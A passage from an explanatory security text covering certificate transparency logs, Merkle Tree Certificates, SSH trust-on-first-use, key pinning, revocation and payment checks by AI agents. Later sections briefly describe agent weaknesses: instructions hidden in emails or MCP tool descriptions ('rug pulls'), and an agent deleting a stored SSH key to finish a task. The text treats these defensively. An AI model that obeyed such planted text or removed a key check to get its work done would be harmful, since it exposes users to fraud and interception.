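1. The CA finishes its validation and prepares a *precertificate*. This has the contents of the final certificate plus a marker that makes clients reject it.
2. The CA submits the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which is the operator's signed promise to add the entry to the tree within a fixed time. For the older logs the limit is usually 24 hours.
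4. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to Acme.
5. Acme's server sends the certificate to each visitor. The browser verifies the timestamps with the logs' public keys, which it already has, and refuses the connection if there are too few.

According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), many modern browsers require timestamps from at least two logs. Most other software doesn't require any.

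The browser verifies a promise and does not look at the tree. Asking the log for a proof during the connection would slow the page down, and would tell the operator which site the user was visiting. A late draft of the standard, the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), leaves this check for later: anyone who has seen a timestamp can demand proof of inclusion afterwards, and if the log can't supply one, that is evidence against its operator. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, is the body that standardises internet protocols.)

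This arrangement creates three roles. The *log* stores the entries and signs the root. A *monitor* downloads every new entry and looks for names on its own watch list or its customers'. An *auditor* checks the log by asking for proofs that promised entries are in the tree and that each new root extends the last one. One organisation can have several of these roles. Google and Cloudflare, for example, both run logs and search them.

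### One log, two histories

A Merkle proof shows that an entry belongs under a particular root, but not that everyone else has the same root. A log operator can therefore present a *split view*, giving different trees to different people. Suppose the operator colludes with a thief who holds a false certificate for acme.example. The operator gives the thief's victims roots and proofs from a tree that contains the certificate, and gives Acme's monitor a tree that omits it. Every proof is valid, but Acme never learns of the certificate.

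The operator will be caught if the two groups compare the signed roots he gave them. Two signed roots for the same number of entries but with different hashes prove his misconduct to anyone, and if the trees differ in size, he can't prove that one extends the other. Engineers drafted protocols for browsers to exchange roots with each other and with monitors, but browser makers didn't adopt them. They rely more on asking for timestamps from logs with different operators, so that the thief has to corrupt at least two operators.

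Another defence is the *witness*, an independent organisation that remembers the last root it saw from a log. The witness adds its signature to a new root only after checking a proof that the new root extends the old one. If clients insist on witnesses' signatures, an operator with two trees must either get the witnesses to cooperate or show them the same tree it shows its victims.

### Symantec

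In September 2015, Google's staff found a precertificate in the logs for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. It had been issued by Thawte, a brand of Symantec, which was then one of the largest CAs. Thawte had logged it because it was for an extended validation certificate, and since the start of that year Chrome had given such certificates their special display only if the CA logged them. Symantec said its employees had been running tests, and it fired some of them.

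Symantec's first report listed 23 test certificates for names belonging to five organisations. Google's engineers found more after a few minutes of searching the logs. Symantec looked again and counted a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. Google told Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016 if it wanted Chrome to keep accepting them without trouble.

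In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, searched the logs and found Symantec certificates for example.com that its owner had not authorised, along with a batch of certificates with "test" in their names. These were traced to a South Korean partner that validated applicants on Symantec's behalf. After asking further questions, Google concluded that Symantec had supervised several such partners badly for years, and put the number of affected certificates at 30,000 or more. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to 127. Google's objection was that it couldn't rely on the checks behind the 30,000 certificates, and it did not claim that they were all false. Chrome stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old roots in stages during 2018, by which time Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

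The logs held only a small part of the evidence, but nobody could dispute that part, and it gave Google grounds to demand the rest. Without the logs, Symantec's first count of 23 might well have gone uncorrected.

### Fina and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, a large network company, runs a free DNS resolver at the address 1.1.1.1. Devices that use it over an encrypted connection expect a certificate for that address. An impostor who had such a certificate and was positioned between the device and Cloudflare could read every lookup and forge the answers.

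Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. They also covered names such as test11.hr, most of them unregistered, and at least one named a fictional organisation called TEST D.D. Fina said it had entered 1.1.1.1 by mistake while testing its systems. It revoked nine of the twelve before anyone complained, some within minutes, but kept issuing more.

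All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but more than 18 months passed between the first certificate and the first public report, a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then wrote to Cloudflare through its channel for security reports, and its staff misjudged both messages. Cloudflare's staff learned of the problem on 3 September from a public mailing list. A report posted there, *Mis-issued Certificates for SAN iPAddress:1.1.1.1 by Fina RDC 2020*, noted that Microsoft's root program trusted Fina's root. Apple, Google and Mozilla did not include that root. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

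Cloudflare is about as well placed to watch the logs as anyone. It runs some of them, and it offers its customers alerts about new certificates for their domains. Cloudflare lists three reasons why it missed these:

- its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses;
- it had so many names and certificates that, without better filters, its staff couldn't review the alerts by hand;
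- because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

There is no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Fina says that it kept the private keys to itself and destroyed them, but Cloudflare cannot verify this. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Most DNS software does not require timestamps, so Fina's certificates would have worked there even if Fina had not logged them.

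Google spotted the Thawte precertificate within days because its staff were looking for "google.com". The Fina certificates were just as public, but nobody was effectively watching for 1.1.1.1. A log protects a name only if somebody watches for that name and can recognise a false entry. After the country-code hijacks of September 2026, Google searched the logs for other affected organisations and urged owners to monitor all their domains, which suggests that many don't. A small supplier such as Acme may never have heard of the logs.

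### Cheaper logs

An older CT log is a database that monitors query for ranges of entries and auditors query for proofs. The operator's servers compute each reply, which gets expensive when there are billions of entries and many monitors each request all of them.

Newer *tile-based* logs publish the tree as ordinary files. Each file, or tile, holds a row of up to 256 hashes, which is enough to rebuild eight levels of the tree. An auditor downloads the tiles it needs and works out the proof itself. A log of two billion entries has 31 levels, so a proof takes four tiles. A full tile never changes, so the operator can keep it in cheap storage and let other servers hold copies. Tile-based logs also generally add an entry to the tree before returning the timestamp, which removes most of the 24-hour gap. Let's Encrypt, which has run logs since 2019, announced in 2025 that it would close its older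 logs and keep the tile-based ones.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

The larger change under way is a response to quantum computers, which could one day forge the signatures that certificates and logs rely on. Signature schemes that should resist them exist, but they are bulky. Let's Encrypt gives the sizes: a signature takes 64 bytes with the common P-256 scheme, 256 bytes with RSA-2048, and 2,420 bytes with ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller new standards. An ML-DSA-44 public key takes 1,312 bytes. A typical connection carries five signatures and two public keys, and two of those signatures are usually log timestamps. The totals follow:

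| Design | Signatures | Public keys | Total in bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current design, P-256 | 5 × 64 | 2 × 64 | 448 |
| Current design, RSA-2048 | 5 × 256 | 2 × 256 | 1,792 |
| Current design, ML-DSA-44 | 5 × 2,420 | 2 × 1,312 | 14,724 |
| Merkle Tree Certificate, ML-DSA-44 | 1 × 2,420 | 1 × 1,312 | 3,732, plus the proof |

Let's Encrypt cites Cloudflare's finding that a meaningful share of connections fail once this data exceeds about ten kilobytes, and that the rest get slower. The logs would also grow, as transparency.dev points out.

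With Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs), a CA enters certificates in its own tree and signs the root, instead of signing each certificate separately. One signature can cover millions of certificates. Browsers fetch recent signed roots, called *landmarks*, in the background. Acme's server then only has to send its public key, a proof that its certificate lies under a landmark, and the usual signature showing that it holds the private key. For a tree of four million certificates, the proof is 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes.

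A browser without a recent landmark needs a larger, "standalone" certificate that carries signatures on the root. A site will get a "slow" certificate at once and a "fast" one typically a couple of hours later (Ristić, 2026, *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*). Ristić expects some sites to have as many as four certificates for a while, including the older RSA and elliptic-curve ones.

Let's Encrypt writes that the authentication data in the usual case is smaller than in today's connections. Its own figures don't support this for signatures and keys alone, where an MTC needs 3,732 bytes, far fewer than 14,724 but more than the 1,792 for RSA. The claim could still be true of whole connections, since an MTC also removes the intermediate certificate.

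According to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), a CA cannot issue an MTC without including it in a public tree. The mathematics guarantees that the certificate is in a tree, but other people have to make sure that the tree is public. Each CA runs its own log under this design (InfoQ, 2025), so a dishonest CA could try to keep a second tree for its victims. *Cosigners* guard against this by acting as witnesses. Google plans "mirroring" cosigners, which keep copies of the tree. Apple will require three cosignatures and limit the certificates to seven days, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026).

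#### Where the work stands in December 2026

MTCs are not yet in ordinary use. The specification, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, 2026), was still an IETF working draft in April. Chrome and Cloudflare have been testing the design on live traffic, with a conventional certificate as a backup for every MTC. As of February, Chrome planned to let established log operators start issuing MTCs in the first quarter of 2027 and to admit other CAs in the third.

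Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, promises availability "very early next year" and adds that most other major browsers have announced support. Cloudflare intends to become a CA and issue MTCs in the first quarter of 2027. Its applications to four root programs were all pending at the end of September, when Zorz (2026) reported on the plan in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*. Let's Encrypt aimed to have a test system by late 2026 and a working one in 2027. In November, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced that a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency will support that work until the end of 2027.

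Google also said on 3 December 2026 that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificates from any CA that uses a P-256 key. It gave little reason. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, connects the decision with a warning US agencies issued the day before that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Nobody has said publicly what those discoveries are.

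The logs let outsiders measure the effect within a day. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) found that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 CA, close to Google's figure of 25%. Google's CA, which Hurst founded, accounts for about two thirds of these P-256-dependent certificates.

It's less clear how MTCs will serve software other than browsers, including the command-line tools and libraries that many agents use. A user raised this question in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *A Post-Quantum Future for Let's Encrypt*. Browser makers can deliver landmarks with their updates, but small programs have no such channel. They could use the standalone certificates, but each connection would then carry more data.

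### Logs of people's keys

Encrypted messaging has the same problem as the web. When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone asks the messaging company for Bob's public key. A company that is dishonest, hacked or under orders could send its own key instead, read Alice's message, then encrypt it with Bob's real key and pass it on to him.

CONIKS, a design that Marcela Melara and colleagues published in 2015, deals with this by turning the company's directory into a Merkle tree:

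1. The company computes a position in the tree from each username, using a secret key, in a way that others can verify but can't reverse. Outsiders therefore cannot list the users. Each name has exactly one possible position.
2. At regular intervals the company signs the root and publishes it. Each root includes a hash of the one before.
3. When Alice's phone asks for Bob's key, it gets the key and a proof that this key sits at Bob's position.
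4. Bob's phone regularly looks up its own entry and checks that the key is still his.

In a CT log, an entry for acme.example can be anywhere, so Acme has to read the entire log or pay somebody to do it. In CONIKS, Bob's phone automatically checks a single position, and Bob needn't know that the directory exists. A company that wanted to deceive Alice would have to put a false key where Bob's phone would find it, or show Alice and Bob different roots. Outside auditors can expose a company that shows different roots by comparing them.

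WhatsApp introduced a directory of this general kind in 2023, and Cloudflare later became an outside auditor. When a user opens the encryption screen for a contact, the app checks the contact's key against the directory. Apple added Contact Key Verification to iMessage in December 2023. Users have to switch it on. Their devices then check their own entries and their contacts' keys, and warn them if something doesn't match. Two people can also compare a short code in person or over the phone.

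These directories show which key the company assigns to an account, but not who is holding Bob's phone. If a thief takes over Bob's phone number and registers a new device, Bob's account gets a new key, and the directory records it correctly. To Alice, this looks the same as Bob buying a new phone, which happens far more often.

### Checking the logs before a payment

The agent with the Acme invoice could search the logs before it sends any money, since its software already has the server's certificate. It could look up when that certificate first appeared, which CA issued it, and what other certificates exist for the domain. It might learn that the certificate is 40 minutes old and comes from a CA that Acme has never used.

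The appearance of a new certificate from an unfamiliar CA would not show that the certificate is false, because a company that moves to a new hosting provider can easily get one within the hour. The certificate's form would not show this either, since the registry hijackers of September 2026 got certificates that were formally no different from genuine ones.

A certificate's newness is only weak evidence that it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that Acme replaces its certificate every 30 days, and that one payment in 100,000 involves a false certificate, always less than a day old. Of 100,000 payments, about 3,300 will involve a genuine certificate that is less than a day old, so a warning about a new certificate will be right about once in 3,300 times. If Acme instead uses seven-day certificates and replaces them every four days, there will be 25,000 false warnings for each correct one.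 Certificate lifetimes are getting shorter, and Ristić notes that even conventional certificates will be limited to 47 days from March 2029.

A new certificate from a new CA is rarer. If Acme changes its CA once every two years, the agent will see about 140 false warnings in 100,000 payments, few enough for a firm to investigate. But a thief who knows about the check can read the same logs and get his certificate from Acme's usual CA. Let's Encrypt is free and serves a large part of the web, so in many cases he would use the same CA as Acme even without reading the logs.

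The log's history is probably more useful against acme-billing.example, the thief's own domain. If a supplier has sent invoices for six years and the domain in the latest one got its first certificate last Tuesday, the invoice should be checked before it is paid. However, a patient thief can register the domain and get a certificate a year in advance, and a legitimate new supplier will also have a short history.

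The agent's response to a warning matters more than the warning. Refusing to pay would mostly hurt honest suppliers. Asking the user "this certificate is new, continue?" doesn't give her the information she needs to decide. Delaying the payment can help, because it gives Acme's monitor time to find the certificate and Acme time to object, and a hijack may be over before the money moves. Some of the September hijackers' certificates stayed valid for almost a week, so an overnight delay would have been too short, but a full week would have outlasted them. No delay would have helped with the Fina certificates, since nobody was effectively watching for them.

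The week has to start at the first attempt to pay, because a seven-day certificate is replaced before it is a week old. After the week, the agent should look up the domain afresh, fetch the payment details again and compare them with the first set. If a hijacker had put his own account number on Acme's page and has since lost control of the domain, the two numbers will differ. Most invoices can wait a week. For a purchase that can't, the agent needs a second check that doesn't depend on the domain, such as calling a telephone number from the original contract or comparing the account with the one the user paid last time. If the user has paid the same account for years, the age of Acme's certificate hardly matters.

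## Remembering a key after first contact

When an agent compares the account number on an invoice with the one the user paid last time, it checks *continuity* (whether this is the same party as before) but not *identity* (whether this is the party the user intended). A thief who has posed as Acme since the first invoice will pass this check every time, and the real Acme will fail it when it changes banks.

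*Trust on first use* (TOFU) is a security method that relies only on a key staying the same. The client accepts the key without proof at first contact, stores it, and flags any later change. The best-known example is SSH (Secure Shell), which administrators use to control remote servers and programmers use to send code to sites such as GitHub. Ylonen, who invented SSH, writes in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (2019) that it had to work without a central authority for keys because none existed for ordinary servers in 1995.

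### SSH's three cases

Every SSH server has at least one *host key*, a key pair that it uses to prove it is the same server as before. When a client connects, the server sends the public key and proves that it holds the private one. The client then looks for the server's name in a local file, usually called known_hosts. Neef and Wisiol (2022), in *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*, describe three possible outcomes:

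1. **Known key.** The file lists this key under this name. The connection goes ahead and the user sees nothing unusual.
2. **Unknown host.** The file has no entry for the name. The client shows a *fingerprint*, which is a short hash of the key, and asks whether to continue. If the user types "yes", the client stores the key permanently.
3. **Changed key.** The file has a different key under this name. The client prints a large warning that someone may be intercepting the connection, adds that the key may simply have changed, and disconnects. The user has to correct the file before she can connect.

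In the second and third cases, the user should get the correct fingerprint another way, such as by phoning the server's administrator, and compare it with the one on the screen.

A script can't telephone anyone to check an unfamiliar key, so OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, has a setting that accepts unknown hosts without asking but still refuses hosts whose keys have changed. Another setting lets the client connect even when the key has changed, with some restrictions, but this gives up most of the benefit of remembering the key.

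### What the memory is worth

Suppose an attacker is present at 0.1% of contacts, independently each time, and nobody checks fingerprints. A client that remembers keys and always refuses changed ones can accept an attacker's key only at first contact, so its risk is 0.1% however often it connects afterwards. If the attacker is present at the first contact but not the second, the server's real key will trigger the changed-key warning, giving the user a chance to discover the attack.

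A client that forgets every key treats each contact as the first. Over 1,000 contacts, its chance of at least one exposure is

P = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Those figures assume that the first client never gives in. If its user overrides a share *a* of changed-key warnings, the chance becomes 1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.001a)^999:

| Share of warnings overridden | Chance of at least one exposure in 1,000 contacts |
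| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 39% |
| All | 63% |

A user who overrides every warning is no safer than one whose client remembers no keys. Real attacks also cluster in time, because an attacker who controls a network may stay there for weeks. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the gap between them.

The calculation probably applies to AI agents too, although this is an inference. Agents often run in containers, isolated environments that their operators create for a task and then delete. If each container starts with an empty known_hosts file, every server is unknown to it. An agent that connects to the same server in 1,000 separate tasks then has the 63% risk, even though each container uses TOFU correctly. The operator can avoid this by keeping the file outside the container or by putting verified keys into the image the containers start from. But a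 wrong key in that image would mislead every agent that uses it.

### Whether people check fingerprints

Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, planned to test whether users would notice if a server's key fingerprint was replaced with a similar one. Attackers can produce these look-alikes by generating keys until one has a hash that begins with the right digits. He first asked support staff at two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users between them, how many people had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it had changed in the past several years. The staff couldn't recall or find a record of anyone doing so. Gutmann dropped the experiment because look-alike fingerprints could hardly prompt fewer checks than completely different ones had.

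Gutmann's evidence comes from support staff's memories and records, so it would miss anyone who asked a colleague or looked on a website. For example, when GitHub changed a key in March 2023, a Perl developer asked a mailing list whether the change was genuine or an attack, and Mottram (2023) replied with a link to GitHub's announcement. But Ylonen's experience with large companies matches Gutmann's finding, and he adds that checking is too cumbersome for even experts to do reliably.

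Gutmann also describes an attack that avoids the changed-key warning. The attacker's server claims to support only a different version of the SSH protocol, which uses a different kind of key. The client has no key of that kind stored for the server, so it shows the milder prompt for an unknown host. That version is now obsolete, but the attack is still relevant to the design of agents' memory. If an agent has dealt with Acme before and Acme now appears with a new type of credential, the software should treat this as a change, not as a first contact.

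#### Fingerprints in the DNS

Software could do the comparison instead. An *SSHFP record* holds a server's fingerprint in the DNS, where the client can look it up at first contact. The client can rely on the record only if DNSSEC protects it.

Neef and Wisiol looked for these records at a million popular domains and at 136.5 million names from certificate logs. About 1 name in 10,000 had any. Of the 10,378 names from the logs whose servers presented at least one matching key, 6,482 had no DNSSEC protection. OpenSSH had supported the records for nearly 20 years by then, but doesn't use them unless someone changes a setting. Ylonen blames slow adoption of DNSSEC and the way most organisations control their DNS, which makes it laborious to update a record every time a server's key changes.

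In *Fix it*, Hennig, Neef and Mayer report emailing 518 owners of German domains in March 2024 to tell them that their SSHFP records didn't match the server or lacked DNSSEC. Many messages bounced, leaving 350 notifications to analyse. About 27% of these owners corrected the fault within five weeks, but everyone in the study was sent a message, so we don't know how many would have acted without one. Some owners dealt with the problem by deleting the records, so their users had to go back to checking fingerprints by hand.

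The replies help to explain the other 73%. In the 50 that the researchers analysed, 16 respondents said the fault was not a problem for them, and seven said they could do nothing because it lay with an outside provider. Around 46% of the sites without DNSSEC used one hosting company that didn't offer it.

#### Faces instead of fingerprints

Designers of encrypted messaging have tried to make the check easier. In one proposal, the app shows the other person's social media accounts, and the user confirms that the accounts belong to the person they mean to contact. The app then checks that those accounts advertise the same key as the messaging company's server does.

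Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena (2026), in *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, tested what happens when the company's server supplies fake accounts along with a fake key. Thirty participants, most of whom described their security skills as proficient, each judged 40 sets of accounts. They accepted the fakes 93.33% of the time, nearly as often as the accounts that stood for the real contact (96.33%), but accepted accounts with an unrelated person's name and picture only 2% of the time. They spent about 31 seconds on both the fakes and the accounts that stood for the real contact, so haste does not explain the errors.

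The researchers created all the accounts, including the "real" ones, and gave the fakes the same picture and name. Participants therefore had almost no information to tell them apart, so the study provides little evidence about whether they could have recognised the long-standing account of someone they knew. It does show that an attacker can pass a check based on public information by copying that information. Alatawi and colleagues conclude that if the service is dishonest, the check needs something the attacker can't forge or something the user already knows. A stored key or account number meets the second condition, and software can compare it exactly.

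### The wrong site, remembered correctly

In 2007 the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis tried to connect to a server at sourceforge.net but typed "soruceforge.net". *Why Key Fingerprints are Important* (Spinellis, 2007) reproduces the session. His client reported an unknown host, he typed "yes", and the client permanently stored the host's key. He noticed the mistake only when the server asked for a password, because he normally logged in with his own key. He thought the site was probably not a phishing attempt.

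TOFU worked as intended, tying a key to the name he had typed. If he had gone back to the misspelt name, the client would have recognised the key and connected without prompting him. Comparing fingerprints might not have protected him either, since the owner of soruceforge.net could have published a genuine fingerprint for that server.

If a user connects to a server every week and her client suddenly reports it as unknown, she has probably typed the wrong name or lost her file of known keys. SSH can't use this clue because it has no information about which server she meant, but an agent might. If the user says "pay Acme as usual" and the agent has no record of the payee, the missing record conflicts with "as usual", and the agent should stop and ask rather than create a new one.

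### When an honest key changes

On 24 March 2023 GitHub replaced one of the host keys that programmers' computers had stored for years. GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) explains that the private key had briefly appeared in a public repository, apparently by accident. GitHub had no reason to think anyone had misused it. Users whose computers had stored the old key saw the full changed-key warning, some of them about two and a half hours before the replacement, while GitHub was preparing it.

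When GitHub replaced its RSA SSH host key in 2023, people could ask one another what had happened, but automated jobs stopped. One subscriber to an Argonne National Laboratory mailing list reported more than 100 emails about failed jobs (*GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, 2023). The hosting company Flying Circus (2023) searched all its customers' virtual machines for the old key and planned to replace it centrally.

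To restore trust, GitHub published the new key on its website, along with a command that fetched it over an ordinary web connection. Users who followed the instructions were relying on a certificate authority to vouch for the website, which was reasonable because an impostor would have needed to interfere with the web connection as well. But although GitHub could stop using the old key, it could not delete the entry for it from other people's computers. Anyone who had copied the old private key could still impersonate GitHub to any client that kept the entry, and that client would have shown no warning.

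Clients that used either of GitHub's two newer types of key were unaffected, which suggests handling planned changes by giving clients the next key before retiring the old one. According to *Secure Shell Maintenance (sshm) Internet Drafts*, a 2026 proposal by Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, would standardise a way for a server to tell clients about all its host keys. The client learns the new keys over a connection already authenticated with an old one. This can't safely repair a leak, because a thief with the old key could use the same feature to introduce their own keys.

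#### HTTP key pinning

The web's version of remembered keys was HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP). *Pinning* means telling a client in advance to accept only certain keys for a name. With HPKP, a site sent each browser a list of key hashes and how long to remember them. During that time, the browser rejected any certificate chain that didn't include one of those keys, even if a trusted CA had signed it. This would have protected returning visitors from fraudulent certificates like DigiNotar's, but not first-time visitors.

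Pinning also let site owners lock out their own visitors. If a site lost its pinned keys, or changed to a certificate that didn't use them, returning visitors could not connect until the pin expired. An SSH user can delete an old key, but a site's owner had no way to remove a pin from a browser that refused to connect. Smashing Magazine, a site for web designers, was unavailable to most of its visitors from 21 to 25 October 2016 for this reason.

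An attacker could also exploit HPKP by getting a false certificate and sending visitors pins for his own keys. After the owner regained control, those visitors' browsers would reject the genuine site. The registry hijackers of September 2026 controlled the names they took only briefly, but with HPKP they could have kept visitors from the genuine sites for months.

SecurityWeek reported that only 375 of the million most popular sites used HPKP in August 2016. In *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, Palmer (2017) announced Chrome's plan to drop it. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* cites very low adoption, hostile pinning and the risk of making a site unreachable, and advises owners to rely on certificate logs instead. Chrome removed HPKP in version 72. An owner's mistakes do less harm with logs than with pins, but a pin would have blocked a false certificate outright.

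### Certificates for SSH servers

TOFU works poorly in large organisations because servers change constantly. Ylonen estimates that a company with 100,000 servers may easily reinstall 2,000 of them a day, usually with new host keys. At that rate of 2% a day, an administrator who connects to 25 different servers every day would see a false warning about every second day. Refusing every changed key would prevent people from doing their jobs. Some companies avoid the warnings by sharing host keys between machines, which is worse. Ylonen found one very technically capable organisation with 30,000 machines that shared a single host key, so a thief who took the key from any of them could impersonate all the others.

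SSH *host certificates* solve much of this. The organisation creates its own certificate authority and installs the authority's public key on its employees' computers. The authority signs a certificate for each server that ties its host key to its name. When an employee connects, her client verifies the signature instead of asking her about a fingerprint, even at first contact. If an administrator reinstalls the server, the authority signs a certificate for its new key and nobody sees a warning.

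This brings back third-party vouching, but the authority certifies only one organisation's servers. The organisation has to guard the authority's key, because anyone who stole it could impersonate every server. Ylonen had not seen OpenSSH's certificates in wide use, mostly for lack of good tools to issue and distribute them. Their format was also specific to OpenSSH. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026) proposes a standard version for both hosts and users.

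A company that runs many agents could install its own certificate authority's key in their containers, so that even a new container could recognise all the company's servers. An agent would still need a remembered key or a public CA to recognise Acme's server or anyone else outside the company.

### Payees, server keys and tools

Remembering works best when honest changes are rare and easy to check, as they are with bank accounts. If a firm has 50 suppliers and each changes its account once in ten years, the firm has five honest changes a year to check. If thieves also send it one false change a year, one in six of the changes it checks will be fraudulent. A clerk can easily check all six by telephone, using numbers the firm already had on file.

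The first payment gets no such protection, so somebody has to confirm the account by another route before the agent stores it. Separate software should hold the records and require a person's approval to change them, so that the agent can't change them by itself. A false change can arrive as an email saying "our bank details have changed, please update your files", which a language model may treat as a request to carry out. SSH's warning has a similar weakness, because it includes an instruction to add the correct key to the file "to get rid of this message". An agent trying to finish a task could delete the old key and accept whatever the server offers next.

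Tools change far more often than bank accounts. Many agents find and use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. An MCP server gives each tool a name, a description for the model to read, and a schema for the arguments it accepts. The publisher can change a tool after the user has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, uses the term *rug pull* for a server that earns trust and then replaces its descriptions, alters its code or sends requests to a different address.

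*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different host. Kraishan assumes most of the moves were routine. His scan for openly malicious tool descriptions found none in 14,353 servers, although it would have missed disguised ones. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the latest versions of the servers it studied had modified 32.5% of their original tools and removed another 22.1%. An agent that objected to every change would therefore object mostly to legitimate ones.

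Current software tends toward the opposite extreme. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight MCP products and found none that asked for new approval when a tool began to accept more kinds of input, though it couldn't determine what two of them did. Such a change can matter a great deal. In one release of Desktop Commander, a tool for running commands accepted a command and a time limit. The next release also let the agent choose the command interpreter. A user's rule about safe commands, written for one interpreter, might not hold for another.

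Ameur and colleagues then compared four rules for when to ask the user again, using 604 releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026:

| Ask again when | Requests | What gets through without a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
| the input schema changes | 1,197 | The above, and new descriptions |
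| the schema allows new values, or the check can't tell (the SchemaCaps rule) | 645 | The above, and new behaviour released alongside a narrower schema |
| calls that used to work would now fail | 617 | New descriptions, new behaviour, and 412 changes that widened what a tool accepts |

The SchemaCaps rule catches all 412 of those changes with only 28 more requests than the weakest rule, but it keeps requests low partly by ignoring 807 changes that affect only descriptions and titles. The model reads a tool's description to decide how to use it, so a thief can put instructions there without touching the schema. Nobody will read 807 harmless edits carefully, but letting them all through unseen would be unsafe. Where possible, the agent could keep using the approved version until somebody has reviewed the new one.

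That is feasible for a tool that runs on the user's own machine. Kraishan recommends storing a hash of the package so that software can confirm the code matches what the user approved, though the hash must also cover the package's dependencies. With a remote server, the agent can compare only the address, the key, the definition and the answers it gets. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks and found seven tools whose answers had changed while every server still reported the same version. One of them reported current conditions, so its answers were bound to change. A changed answer may mean a new program or new data, and the agent can't always tell which from what it has stored.

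## Withdrawing trust from certificates and authorities

SSH gave GitHub no way to withdraw its leaked key from other people's computers, but trust in a certificate can end in three ways. *Expiry* takes effect on a date in the certificate, so any client with a working clock can enforce it by itself. *Revocation* means that the CA declares one certificate invalid before that date, for example because a thief has copied the private key. *Distrust* means that a root program stops accepting a whole CA, and with it every certificate that depends on that CA's root. Clients have to be told about a revocation or a distrust, and clients other than browsers often never are.

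### Why browsers stopped asking the CA

The oldest way to announce revocations is the *certificate revocation list* (CRL), a signed file of the serial numbers a CA has revoked. The client downloads the file from an address given in the certificate and looks for the certificate's serial number. These files can run to megabytes, which is a lot to download before showing a page. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the client instead sends the CA one serial number and gets back a short signed answer. The drawback is that the CA learns from these requests which sites people visit. Fox-IT used such requests to count DigiNotar's victims.

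The CA's server sometimes doesn't respond to a browser's check, for innocent reasons such as an outage or a hotel network that blocks traffic until the guest logs in. If this happened on one connection in 1,000 and browsers failed closed, refusing to connect without a response, a person who opens 100 connections a day would lose access to a site about every ten days. Browsers therefore failed open and connected anyway. In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. A thief who wants to use a stolen key has to intercept the victim's traffic, and from that position he can usually block the check as well.

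In a variant called *stapling*, the website fetches the CA's answer and sends it with the certificate. This is faster and more private, but a thief with a stolen key can leave the answer out. Owners could ask for a flag in the certificate that made the answer compulsory, but few did. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates.

Browser makers began collecting the CAs' revocation lists themselves and sending browsers a digest in the background. Chrome's CRLSets (2012) and Firefox's OneCRL (2015) are short lists, mainly of intermediate certificates and emergency revocations. To hide a revocation from a browser, an attacker has to block its updates in advance, which is much harder than blocking one request.

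CRLite, which Firefox introduced for desktop users in 2025, covers nearly all revoked certificates. It relies on *Bloom filters*, compact tables that always match the items put into them but also match a small share of other items by mistake. CT logs make the method possible, because they give Mozilla a list of the valid certificates to test for mistakes. Say there are 1,000 revoked certificates and 100,000 valid ones, and each filter is wrong 1% of the time:

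1. Filter 1 holds the 1,000 revoked certificates. About 1,000 valid ones match it by mistake.
2. Filter 2 holds those 1,000 valid certificates. About 10 revoked ones match it by mistake.
3. Filter 3 holds those 10 revoked certificates. About 10 of the valid ones in filter 2 match it by mistake.
4. Filter 4 holds those 10 valid certificates. Probably none of the 10 in filter 3 matches it, so the series can end.

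The browser checks the certificate against the filters in order until one doesn't match. The certificate is valid if that is filter 1 or 3, and revoked if it is filter 2 or 4. A certificate that matches all four is valid. The answer is correct for every certificate Mozilla knew about when it built the filters. Firefox now uses a more compact structure based on a similar principle and needs roughly 300 kilobytes of updates a day.

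### Shorter lives

A short life limits the damage when clients never hear of a revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted a schedule that Apple had proposed:

| Date of issue | Longest life of a certificate | Longest time a CA may reuse a domain check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
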